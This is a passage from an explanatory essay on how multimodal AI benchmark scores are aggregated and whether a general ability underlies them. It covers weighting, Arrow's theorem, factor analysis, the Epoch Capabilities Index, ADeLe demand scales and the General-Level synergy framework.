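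In MERA Multi, Chervyakov and colleagues give each modality a third of the total score and divide that third equally among its tasks. With three video tasks and eleven image tasks, each video task counts for 11.1% of the score and each image task for 3.0%. Giving all 18 tasks the same weight would be just as easy to defend, but it would reduce video's share from a third to a sixth.

Even with equal weights, a benchmark can also affect the ranking more than others if its scores are more spread out. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robot-related vision. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 18.1 points on RefSpatial-Bench, in which a model has to point to a place in an image, and 6.1 on CV-Bench. In a plain mean, a model therefore gains about three times as much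 from scoring one standard deviation above average on RefSpatial-Bench as from doing so on CV-Bench.

Missing scores can raise a model's average. Suppose the second task uses audio, which A can't accept. If the tester averages only the tasks that A attempted, A gets 70, more than it got when it took all three. Chervyakov and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the average over attempted tasks by *coverage*, the share of the suite that the model attempted. If the tasks have equal weights, A gets $70 \times 2/3 = 46.7$.

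This gives the same result as scoring missing modalities as zero, because the number of attempted tasks cancels out, although they present it as a way to avoid those arbitrary zeros. The benefit comes from publishing the two parts separately, which lets readers tell a narrow model from a weak one. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes voting rules that can handle missing scores, while indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index estimate a model's level from whichever of its test scores are available.

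Gaps like these are common because developers choose which scores to publish. Navasardyan and Davtyan used only the best-documented tests and models, and still had to produce 159 of their 564 scores themselves.

Their data also contain near-copies like the one in the example. Two pointing benchmarks, RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, ranked the models almost identically, and so did EmbSpatial and CV-Bench. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into one column and recalculated the averages, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is good at pointing, fell eight places, and GPT-4o rose nine. They don't call the new ranking the right one, since merging is also a choice. But the changes show how much a model's rank can depend on how many of a suite's benchmarks test what the model is good at.

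Overlap is widespread in text benchmarks too. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates, based on 4,576 models, that the six tests on one public leaderboard provide only about 1.7 independent signals.

### Tasks as voters

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a benchmark *cardinal* if it combines the models' scores, for example by averaging them, and *ordinal* if it uses only each task's ranking of the models, for example by counting wins.

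In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for ordinal benchmarks, which combine the tasks' rankings of models into one overall ranking. With at least three models and three tasks, no ordinal rule can meet all four conditions: (1) no single task dictates the result; (2) if every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too; (3) the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models take part; and (4) the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

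In practice, win counts violate the condition about other models. Zhang and Hardt's example has nine tasks and three models, X, Y and Z. Four tasks rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. Across all head-to-head comparisons, X and Y win 10 each and Z wins 7. If a fourth model is added that loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, although every task still ranks X, Y and Z as before.

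Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. Adding a model doesn't change any other model's mean. But the mean counts every point equally, and Zhang and Hardt note that points are easier to gain on some tasks than on others.

To see how fragile averages are, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order, so in effect it lowers the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of such changes that would alter the overall ranking most. For ordinal benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that, if added, would change the order within that top fifth. They also measured each suite's *diversity*, which is 0 if all tasks rank the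 models identically and 1 if the rankings are effectively random.

More diverse suites were less stable, with a correlation between diversity and instability of 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. On OpenLLM, a varied suite of six text tests, the worst combination moved one of the 100 models by about 85 places. Even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers, one model could move about 45 places. On one leaderboard for image generators, adding weaker models could reverse the order of 40% of the pairs of leading models.

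Some such trade-off is hard to avoid. If models come in the same order on every task, no choice of weights can change the ranking, but if the order varies, the weights help determine which model comes first. This makes it awkward to hold both the second and third premises. The second calls for tasks that differ as much as possible, and the more they differ, the more the single ranking in the third depends on a choice of weights that the scores can't determine.

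These are worst cases, however, and Zhang and Hardt had to search for them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem's last condition is unrealistic for benchmarks, because real rankings follow patterns and don't take every possible form. They look for cases in which the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. A majority vote among the metrics then gives a consistent ranking. On a text exam with 57 subjects, such an arrangement existed for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried.

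Where the pattern fails, a majority vote can produce a cycle. In formal logic, with accuracy, speed and answer length each counting as one vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles for at least one trio of metrics in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Counting wins is harder to rig than averaging scores. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. On a set of 24 text tasks, the typical model needed training on 13 tasks to rank first by mean score, but on 22 to rank first by average win rate. A huge gain on a few tasks can raise the mean a lot, whereas a win counts the same whatever its margin.

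### How much multimodal rankings move in practice

Several benchmarks from 2026 report how their rankings change under other rules. They mostly measure the change with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) tests agents that research a question using text and images. The winner and top three were the same under every scoring rule tested. Changing the weights within one part of the score by up to 30% had little effect (correlation of at least 0.995), but a rule that gave more influence to a system's weakest part lowered the correlation to 0.755. *PathLang* (2026), which uses microscope images of diseased tissue, reports correlations between 0.817 and 1 for nine models.

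*PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranks 42 small models by the harmonic mean of seven scores. Other ways of combining the scores gave rankings that correlated with this one at 0.94 or more, yet some models moved by as many as ten places. The correlation can stay high despite these moves because it describes the whole list. When models range from very weak to very strong, almost any rule will put them in roughly the same order, even if those in one part of the list change places.

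Test rankings tend to agree less on the strongest models, which are the ones most people want to choose among. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MMBench, scores for most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but correlations were clearly lower among the 50 strongest. Weak models tend to be bad at everything, so almost any improvement raises all their scores, while strong models differ in what they are good at.

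Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o nearly tied for first place on MEGA-Bench, with scores of 54.27 and 54.21, but Claude was better at planning and mathematics, and GPT-4o was better at extracting information and answering questions that depend on knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran most tasks both with and without a request to reason step by step, and counted each model's better result. If they had counted only the results without that request, GPT-4o would have led by more than two points.

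No model led in every industry on MKA either. Claude Fable 5.2 led in five of the ten, sharing first place in finance. Gemini 4 Carbon led in healthcare, Gemini 4 Argon in science, and other Claude models in education, construction and law. A hospital that chose by the overall ranking would not get the model that scored best on healthcare tasks. The healthcare ranking is limited evidence, though, because MKA's 200 tasks average only 20 per industry.

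### What an average is good for

Aggregates are still useful despite these problems, because an average is much less noisy than the tests that go into it. MEGA-Bench has about 15 questions per task, so the choice of questions alone gives a model's score on one task a standard error of up to 13 points. Over 505 tasks, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 points. That is still far too large to separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4o, but small enough to show that both were better than GPT-4o mini, which scored 43.07. Averaging reduces only random error, though, so if many of the tasks share a flaw, such as questions that a model can answer without the image, the average has the same flaw.

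Aggregates also require little testing, and designers could reduce it further. Across 18 multimodal benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that a random half of the questions was typically enough to reproduce the ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Predicting the scores themselves to a similar standard took more than 90% of the questions. With four of their 12 benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan kept 78.5% of the useful information, according to a measure that favours benchmarks that spread the models widely and don't repeat one another.

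A weighted mean can have an exact meaning for a buyer. If a company knows that half of its work is reading charts, a third is transcribing speech and the rest is drawing, the mean with those weights estimates how often a model will succeed on that work, provided the tests resemble it. The company can then compare prices. On MKA, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $31.97 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.11, and their scores differed by less than ten points.

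A claim to be the most capable model overall doesn't specify such a mix of work, and the ranking may depend on which mix a reader has in mind. But a model that is better on every task leads under any set of positive weights, by any of the three rules, and however many near-copies somebody adds. The two averages don't show whether Tessera beats its rival on every task, but publishing all five of the rival's scores would.

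## Whether one general ability lies behind scores on many tests

If Tessera beat its rival on all five tests, the reason might be one ability that helps with every task, or the developer might have worked on counting, charts, diagrams, speech and drawing separately. The fourth premise assumes a shared ability, and the prediction that Tessera will cope better with an unfamiliar knitting pattern depends on that assumption.

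Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Researchers now apply his method to the scores of AI models.

### How to extract a general factor

The method starts from a table of scores, such as this invented one for five models on three tests. The last two columns show the results of the calculation.

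| Model | Counting | Charts | Speech | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 55 | 30 | −2.05 | 0.50 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 40 | −1.63 | −0.50 |
| R | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 80 | 65 | 70 | 1.63 | −0.50 |
| T | 90 | 70 | 60 | 2.05 | 0.50 |

Subtracting each test's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation puts the tests on one scale. P's 50 for counting becomes −1.41, and its 55 for charts becomes −0.71. The next step is to correlate every pair of tests. Counting correlates at 0.9 with both charts and speech, and charts and speech correlate at 0.8. Psychologists use the term *positive manifold* for a set of tests that all correlate positively with each other.

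*Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.59 for counting and 0.57 each for charts and speech, so the sum is close to a plain average. This sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.73. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 91% of the total variance of 3.

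The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the variation left over from the first. In this table it is 0.71 times the charts score minus 0.71 times the speech score, and it accounts for 7% of the variation. It separates P and T, which are relatively good at charts, from Q and S, which are relatively good at speech.

*Factor analysis* is a similar method that first sets aside the part of each test's variance that no other test shares. With either method, researchers call a dominant first dimension a *general factor*. To decide how many dimensions to keep, they often use parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

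If every pair of $K$ tests correlates at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in their scores. A large share is therefore another way of reporting high correlations, and it adds no evidence about what causes them. Shares from short and long lists of tests also aren't directly comparable, because five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%, while ten would give 10%.

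### What the analyses have found

On text benchmarks, the general factor explains most of the variance in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributes 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests to it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, though only 19 models had scores on all five. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

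The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a share of 95% on 23 cybersecurity tasks, based on just ten models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used a much more varied collection of tests, and the first component explained only about half of the variance.

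Studies agree less about what comes after the first factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found no further factor that stood out from noise. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In Krakauer's data, a second component explains 7% of the variance, with school mathematics and programming at one end and competition mathematics and graduate-level science at the other.

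Epoch AI's second component is barely larger than chance would produce. Tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, have positive weights on it. The video benchmark Video-MME, a visual physics test called VPCT and very hard mathematics tests have negative weights. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness", and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Neither of the two visual tests is among the 12 benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in the first component, so this "general capability" mostly reflects other skills.

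In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started with four vision-language models, trained a separate copy of each on each of 23 tasks, and tested the originals and all the copies on 29 tasks. In this design, two tests correlate if the same training helps with both. Captioning and question answering loaded mostly on one dominant factor, which Tiong and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of general vision-language ability.

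They then subtracted that factor and found six more. Four of these cover captioning, spatial reasoning, reading text in an image, and reasoning about that text. The other two reflect whether the model had to write its answer or choose it from a list. Training models on tasks with answers of one length also often made them worse at tasks with answers of another length. Some of the correlation between visual tests may therefore come from the form of the answers and have little to do with visual ability.

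*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests 18 models on 24 tasks with biological images. Tasks from the same part of the benchmark correlate at 0.749 on average, and tasks from different parts at 0.534. These figures imply that the first component of the models' rankings accounts for at least 55% of the variance. That is a substantial general factor, but all the tasks are about biology, and none involves sound or drawing.

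Some visual tests correlate weakly or even negatively with other benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Psychologists regard it as one of the best measures of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The models' scores correlated at 0.09 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) introduces VisFactor, a visual test based on ten factors from research on human cognition. VisFactor scores correlate at 0.02 with scores on OCRBench-v2, which tests reading text in images, and at −0.49 with scores on MathVista.

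If one ability lay behind all visual tests, these correlations should be clearly positive. But Haznitrama and colleagues tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could still be well above 0.5, and some of the VisFactor comparisons also rest on few models. The results are a reason to doubt that the general factor in standard benchmarks extends to every visual skill, but are too weak to settle the question.

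### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. Few models have scores on all of them, so ECI borrows from *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

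$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, or ECI, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score is 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The curve is S-shaped because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, accuracy stays near zero while a benchmark is too hard, then rises roughly in line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy.

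WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Turned round, the formula gives the capability that a score $p$ implies:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML both imply that a model has a capability of about 150. If the model scored 39% on WeirdML instead, that score would imply a capability of 140, and no single number would fit both results. The index would fall between the two values and would not show that the model is unusually good at puzzles.

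Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its data from August 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (uncertainty range 158 to 170) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158 to 169). The index could not distinguish between those two, but both were far above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 129.3.

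The calculation would produce an ECI for every model even if no general ability existed. The evidence for a general ability is the match between predicted and real scores, which Epoch AI reports is very good. *JE-IRT* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using a related method that gives each language model a position in a space of many dimensions. The differences between models spread over many of those dimensions, which the paper takes as support for its view that no single score can capture their abilities. However, the spread grows with the number of dimensions the researchers allow, so part of it probably comes from the method.

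Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares ECI to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. It also says that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new models and benchmarks are added to the data. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a rival method, consider this a serious flaw because the scale depends on a population of models that changes every few months. ECI has a more immediate limit for multimodal models. Epoch AI describes it as a measure of language model capability, so Tessera's ECI would reveal little about how well the model follows speech or draws.

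### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone makes scores rise together. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time, release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). If the two tests had nothing in common except this trend, their scores would still correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58$.

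When Krakauer removed the release-date trend from all five tests, the correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but not all of it. The median rank correlation between Epoch AI's own benchmarks is 0.73, but Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

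Comparing models from the same period should remove most of this effect. On four tests, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to conclude that models are becoming more specialised. At most three components can describe the differences between four models, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even in random data. Still, the decline looks like specialisation, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that abilities correlate less among the strongest models on MMBench.

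Model size has a similar effect to release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 text tasks, from logic puzzles to film recommendations. Removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor mainly reflects size. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while Kearns's own statistical model, which includes size, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. But Kearns's model also assumes an S-shaped link between ability and score, as ECI does. A version with the S-shaped link but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the link seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little effect from size.

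Whether the effect of size is a distortion is also debatable. Developers build larger models to make them more capable. If size works by raising a general ability, subtracting its effect removes part of what the analysis is meant to detect. The subtraction is right if size instead improves many separate skills at once, but the correlations look the same in both cases.

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistic, which nobody seriously disputes, from *g* as a single thing in the mind that causes the scores. Psychologists have shown that the statistic can arise without such a cause. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, each test draws on many small skills, and tests correlate because their skills overlap.

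Unrelated skills can produce a general factor if tests share enough of them. Suppose there are 100 such skills, each test uses a random 60, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 60. Two tests would then share 36 skills on average, and their scores would correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. Across ten such tests, a general factor would account for 64% of the variance, close to the 65.6% that researchers found in language models. Yet on average, fewer than one of the 100 skills would appear in all ten tests.

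Multimodal tests overlap in this way. A chart question and an exam question with a diagram both require a model to read small print, follow an instruction and do arithmetic. The speech test also requires it to follow an instruction and perhaps do arithmetic, but not to read small print.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006 to explain the correlations without a single general ability. In this account, abilities start out separate and help one another develop, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child read and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose each of two skills ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. Even if the natural limits are unrelated, the final levels correlate at $2 \times 0.3 / (1 + 0.3^2) \approx 0.55$.

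Scores on different AI benchmarks can also be correlated because developers know the tests and train for them, which has no close parallel in psychology. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

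Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The *FAQ* also says that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make ECI too high for some models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

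A better test would check whether scores on an unusual skill that nobody has trained models for correlate with the general factor. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what the training data contained. New benchmarks also attract more attention when top models fail them, which biases the sample. The image version of Raven's matrices and VisFactor are rough attempts at such a test. Their low correlations fit the contingent world better, but the evidence is limited because so few models were tested.

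The ADeLe Team raises a different objection, that factor analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ. If every model in the table read printed text perfectly, reading would explain none of the variance and no factor for it would appear, even if every test depended on it. A general factor therefore describes how models differ, not what any one of them can do.

The correlations are still useful for prediction, because under any of these explanations a model that does well on five tests will probably do well on a sixth of the same kind. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the knitting pattern. If a single ability produced Tessera's scores, its lead should carry over to the pattern. On Thomson's account, the lead carries over to the extent that reading the pattern takes skills the five tests already use. If the developer trained for each test, there may be no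 lead. The size of the general factor doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't establish the fourth premise.

### How evenly a model succeeds

A general factor belongs to a group of models, and no model has one on its own. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that applies to a single model. It requires a difficulty, $h$, for each question. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of questions of difficulty $h$ that the model gets right. Its *capability* is the area under that curve:

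$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\, dh$$

The next step is to find the average difficulty of the questions it got right:

$$H = \frac{1}{\Psi} \int h\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

If a model gets everything right up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, $H$ is exactly half of $\Psi$. The more its successes stray above that pattern, the larger $H$ becomes. The *spread* measures the excess, and *generality* is its reciprocal:

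$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Take three invented models and a test with equal numbers of questions at every difficulty from 0 to 10. All three models score 60%.

| Model | Success by difficulty | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% up to 6, then 0% | 6 | 3 | 0 | infinite |
| Mixed | 100% up to 4, 50% from 4 to 8, then 0% | 6 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.5 |
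| Erratic | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.2 |

These models have the same average score, but they would be very different to work with. Anyone who can judge a question's difficulty can tell in advance whether Steady will get it right. Erratic solves some of the hardest questions, which would look impressive in a demonstration, but fails 40% of the easiest ones.

The generality measure depends on how question difficulty is measured. If difficulty reflects how many people fail a question, a model that passes college exams but misjudges where a falling letter would land has an uneven curve and low generality. If it reflects how many other models fail the question, the same model's curve might be quite even, and the measure would again depend on a population, in this case the other models.

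This kind of generality is also narrower than the fourth premise. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for the idea of a broad mental capacity. If a developer brought a hundred separate skills up to difficulty 6, the model would have perfect generality even if no shared ability lay behind those skills.

### Scales based on what each question demands

A single scale of difficulty mixes different kinds of difficulty. A question can be hard because it takes a long chain of reasoning or because it requires knowing an obscure fact. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) replaces the single scale with 18. The scales in its method, ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), include reasoning, comprehension, attention, a model's awareness of its own knowledge, and knowledge of several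 subjects.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes what a question at each level requires. GPT-4o assigns every question a level on each scale, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. A question about adjusting a drug dose for a child's weight might get a high level for medical knowledge and a low one for reasoning. Because the levels describe the questions, they can be reused for each new model.

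The researchers then plot, for each scale, how often a model succeeds on questions at each level. Success normally falls as the demand rises. If a model nearly always succeeds on questions up to level 3 for reasoning and mostly fails from level 5, its reasoning ability lies between those levels. The results for the 18 scales form its ability profile. Unlike factor analysis, this method needs only one model, and adding other models to the study doesn't change the profile.

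The ADeLe Team also used the annotations to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions require. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks had a match of zero. Tests with different names may therefore depend on the same skills without claiming to measure them, as Thomson's theory requires for a general factor to appear.

To test whether the scales predict performance, the researchers built a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor uses a question's demand levels to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The researchers report the results as AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

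On new questions from tasks the predictor was trained on, AUROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 and averaged 0.82. On tasks it was not trained on, AUROC ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 and averaged 0.80. The small drop matters because inferring general ability from scores means making a claim about unfamiliar tasks. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.851.

The results show that researchers can predict success on new tasks from a profile of separate abilities, without assuming a general factor. They don't rule out a shared ability behind several of the scales, or show that a model's abilities really divide into these 18 parts. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as researchers then build predictive models and keep the dimensions that prove relevant.

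The published results don't cover multimodal abilities. Some of the 15 models, including GPT-4o, can accept images, but the study treats them as language models. The ADeLe Team mentions multimodal systems only as a possible extension, which would require new rubrics, perhaps for how small or hidden the relevant detail in a picture is, or how much background noise covers a voice. The present scales could rate how much reasoning a chart question demands, but not how hard the chart is to read.

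## General-Level: five levels of generality based on synergy

The size of a general factor can't show whether Tessera's skills help one another. General-Level, the grading framework by Fei and colleagues, is meant to give credit only when a model's skills do. On the General-Level project page, the answer to whether higher scores mean a stronger model is "NO! But synergy does."

*Synergy* here means that learning from one task or modality improves a model's performance on others, and vice versa. Tessera would have synergy between charts and counting if practice with either one made it better at the other. This is close to mutualism, the theory that human abilities help one another develop. But Fei and colleagues treat synergy as a goal for models, while mutualism is meant to explain scores people already have.

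They think few MLLMs have reached that goal. In their view, language models already show synergy among text tasks, and most MLLMs merely rely on this. For example, a model may be good at answering questions about a photo of a violin because its language model was trained on a lot of text about violins. But its training on photos may not improve its writing about music.

In the preprint's abstract, Fei and colleagues describe synergy a little differently, saying that it measures whether a model keeps consistent capabilities across comprehension, generation and modalities. Consistency doesn't require mutual improvement, since a model that is equally poor at describing pictures and drawing them is consistent even if neither skill has helped the other. The scoring rules are closer to mutual improvement, though they measure it only indirectly.

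### The five levels

In a talk on the framework, Fei and colleagues compare it to the levels of driving automation, which run from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The analogy is loose, because the driving levels depend on how much of the work a person still has to do, while General-Level depends on how widely a model's skills help one another.

| Level | Kind of model | Synergy it should show |
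|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist in one task | Not scored |
| 2 | Generalist that handles many tasks | None |
| 3 | Generalist with task-level synergy | Among comprehension tasks, among generation tasks, or both |
| 4 | Generalist with paradigm-level synergy | Between comprehension and generation |
| 5 | Generalist with total synergy | Across comprehension, generation and language |

Level 1 contains specialists such as SAM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They have no score in the framework, but the best specialist's result on each task becomes the *specialist reference score*. A generalist must reach that score to get credit at Level 3 and above.

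Level 5 singles out language because of the one-way borrowing that Fei and colleagues criticise. To reach it, a model must match the best text-only specialists at their own tasks. Fei and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images, sound and other data has improved the model's language.

The earlier *SEED-Bench* (2024) grades models from L0 to L4 by which modalities they can take in and produce. A model at L0 reads and writes text, while one at L4 accepts any mixture of images and text and replies with a mixture of both. The scale measures breadth, so a model could reach L4 without any of its skills having helped another.

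Breadth can also come from a program that passes each request to a suitable specialist. Zhang (2024), a co-author of the framework, excludes such systems in the tutorial *Road to L5 MM Generalist*, writing that a task dispatcher "is NOT synergy". The examples are ViperGPT and Visual Programming, in which a language model writes a short program that calls separate vision models, and none of the models learns from the others.

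### Why the framework compares models with specialists

The General-Level page starts from a strict definition of synergy between two tasks, $A$ and $B$:

$$P_\theta(y \mid A, B) > P_\theta(y \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P_\theta(y \mid A, B) > P_\theta(y \mid B)$$

The left side of each inequality stands for the model's performance after learning both tasks together, and the right side for its performance after learning only one. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for its output.

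Applying this definition to Tessera would require three versions of the model: one trained on charts, one trained on counting, and one trained on both. But Tessera's developer trained it on everything at once, and retraining a large model without some of its tasks is very expensive. General-Bench, the test suite that comes with the framework, has 702 tasks and therefore 246,051 pairs.

Fei and colleagues replace the strict definition of synergy with the assumption that a model with stronger synergy is more likely to beat specialists. They therefore count a win over the best specialist on a task as evidence of synergy. The reasoning is that the specialist has learned only from its own task, so a generalist that does better has probably drawn on something it learned elsewhere. But the generalist may also have won because it is larger or had more data, so a win is indirect evidence at best.

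In their talk, Fei and colleagues call the comparison hard and unfair "but necessary". It is unfair to generalists because they have had no special preparation for the task. This makes a generalist's failures difficult to interpret, since a model with a good deal of synergy could still lose to a specialist that was trained on thousands of similar examples.

### What General-Bench contains

General-Bench has 325,876 samples, or about 464 per task. Its tasks cover 145 skills, 29 subject domains and five modalities: images, video, audio, 3D and language. The designers divide the tasks in every modality except language into comprehension and generation. They built the suite because they considered existing benchmarks, including MMMU and MMT-Bench, too limited in domains, skills, modalities and the balance between comprehension and generation.

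The tasks keep their native answer formats instead of becoming multiple-choice questions. Zhang's tutorial gives examples from an earlier version of the task collection. In separate tasks, the model has to say whether an image contains elephants, mark the pixels that belong to a dog, generate a video of a dog running past a car in the snow, and replace the background of an existing video with a snowy scene. A multiple-choice test could not include most of these without changing what the model has to do.

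Native formats bring native metrics, and the framework's scoring code converts the awkward ones to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. One of them is root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures how far a model's numerical predictions are from the true values. For a language task scored by RMSE, the code turns an error of $x$ into

$$100 \times \left( \frac{2}{1 + e^{-5/x}} - 1 \right)$$

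An error of 1 becomes 98.7 points, an error of 5 becomes 46.2, and an error of 20 becomes 12.4. The number 5 in the formula is a choice, and with 10 in its place, an error of 5 would become 76.2 points. This choice doesn't affect whether the model beats the specialist, as long as both errors go through the same formula, because a smaller error always gets more points. But it does affect how much a win adds to the average. For this language task, the code converts only the model's error, so the comparison is correct only if the specialist's score in the reference file is already converted.

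Fei and colleagues publish the suite in two parts. The open set includes the answers, so developers can use it to check their systems. Rankings use the closed set, which has only the inputs. Withholding the answers makes it harder to train on them. But if the closed set reuses labelled items from well-known public datasets such as VQAv2, GQA and ImageNet, which Zhang's 2024 task collection drew on, a model may still have seen some of the answers in training.

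Running all 702 tasks is a lot of work, and few models can attempt them all. Fei (2025), in *Beyond Evaluation*, describes four kinds of leaderboard, called scopes, that let developers enter only part of the suite:

| Scope | Leaderboards | What a model must attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | One main board | All tasks and modalities |
| B | Seven: four for single modalities, three for combinations | Comprehension and generation within the chosen modality or combination |
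| C | Eight: two for each of four modalities | Either comprehension or generation in one modality |
| D | Many small boards | One group of related skills |

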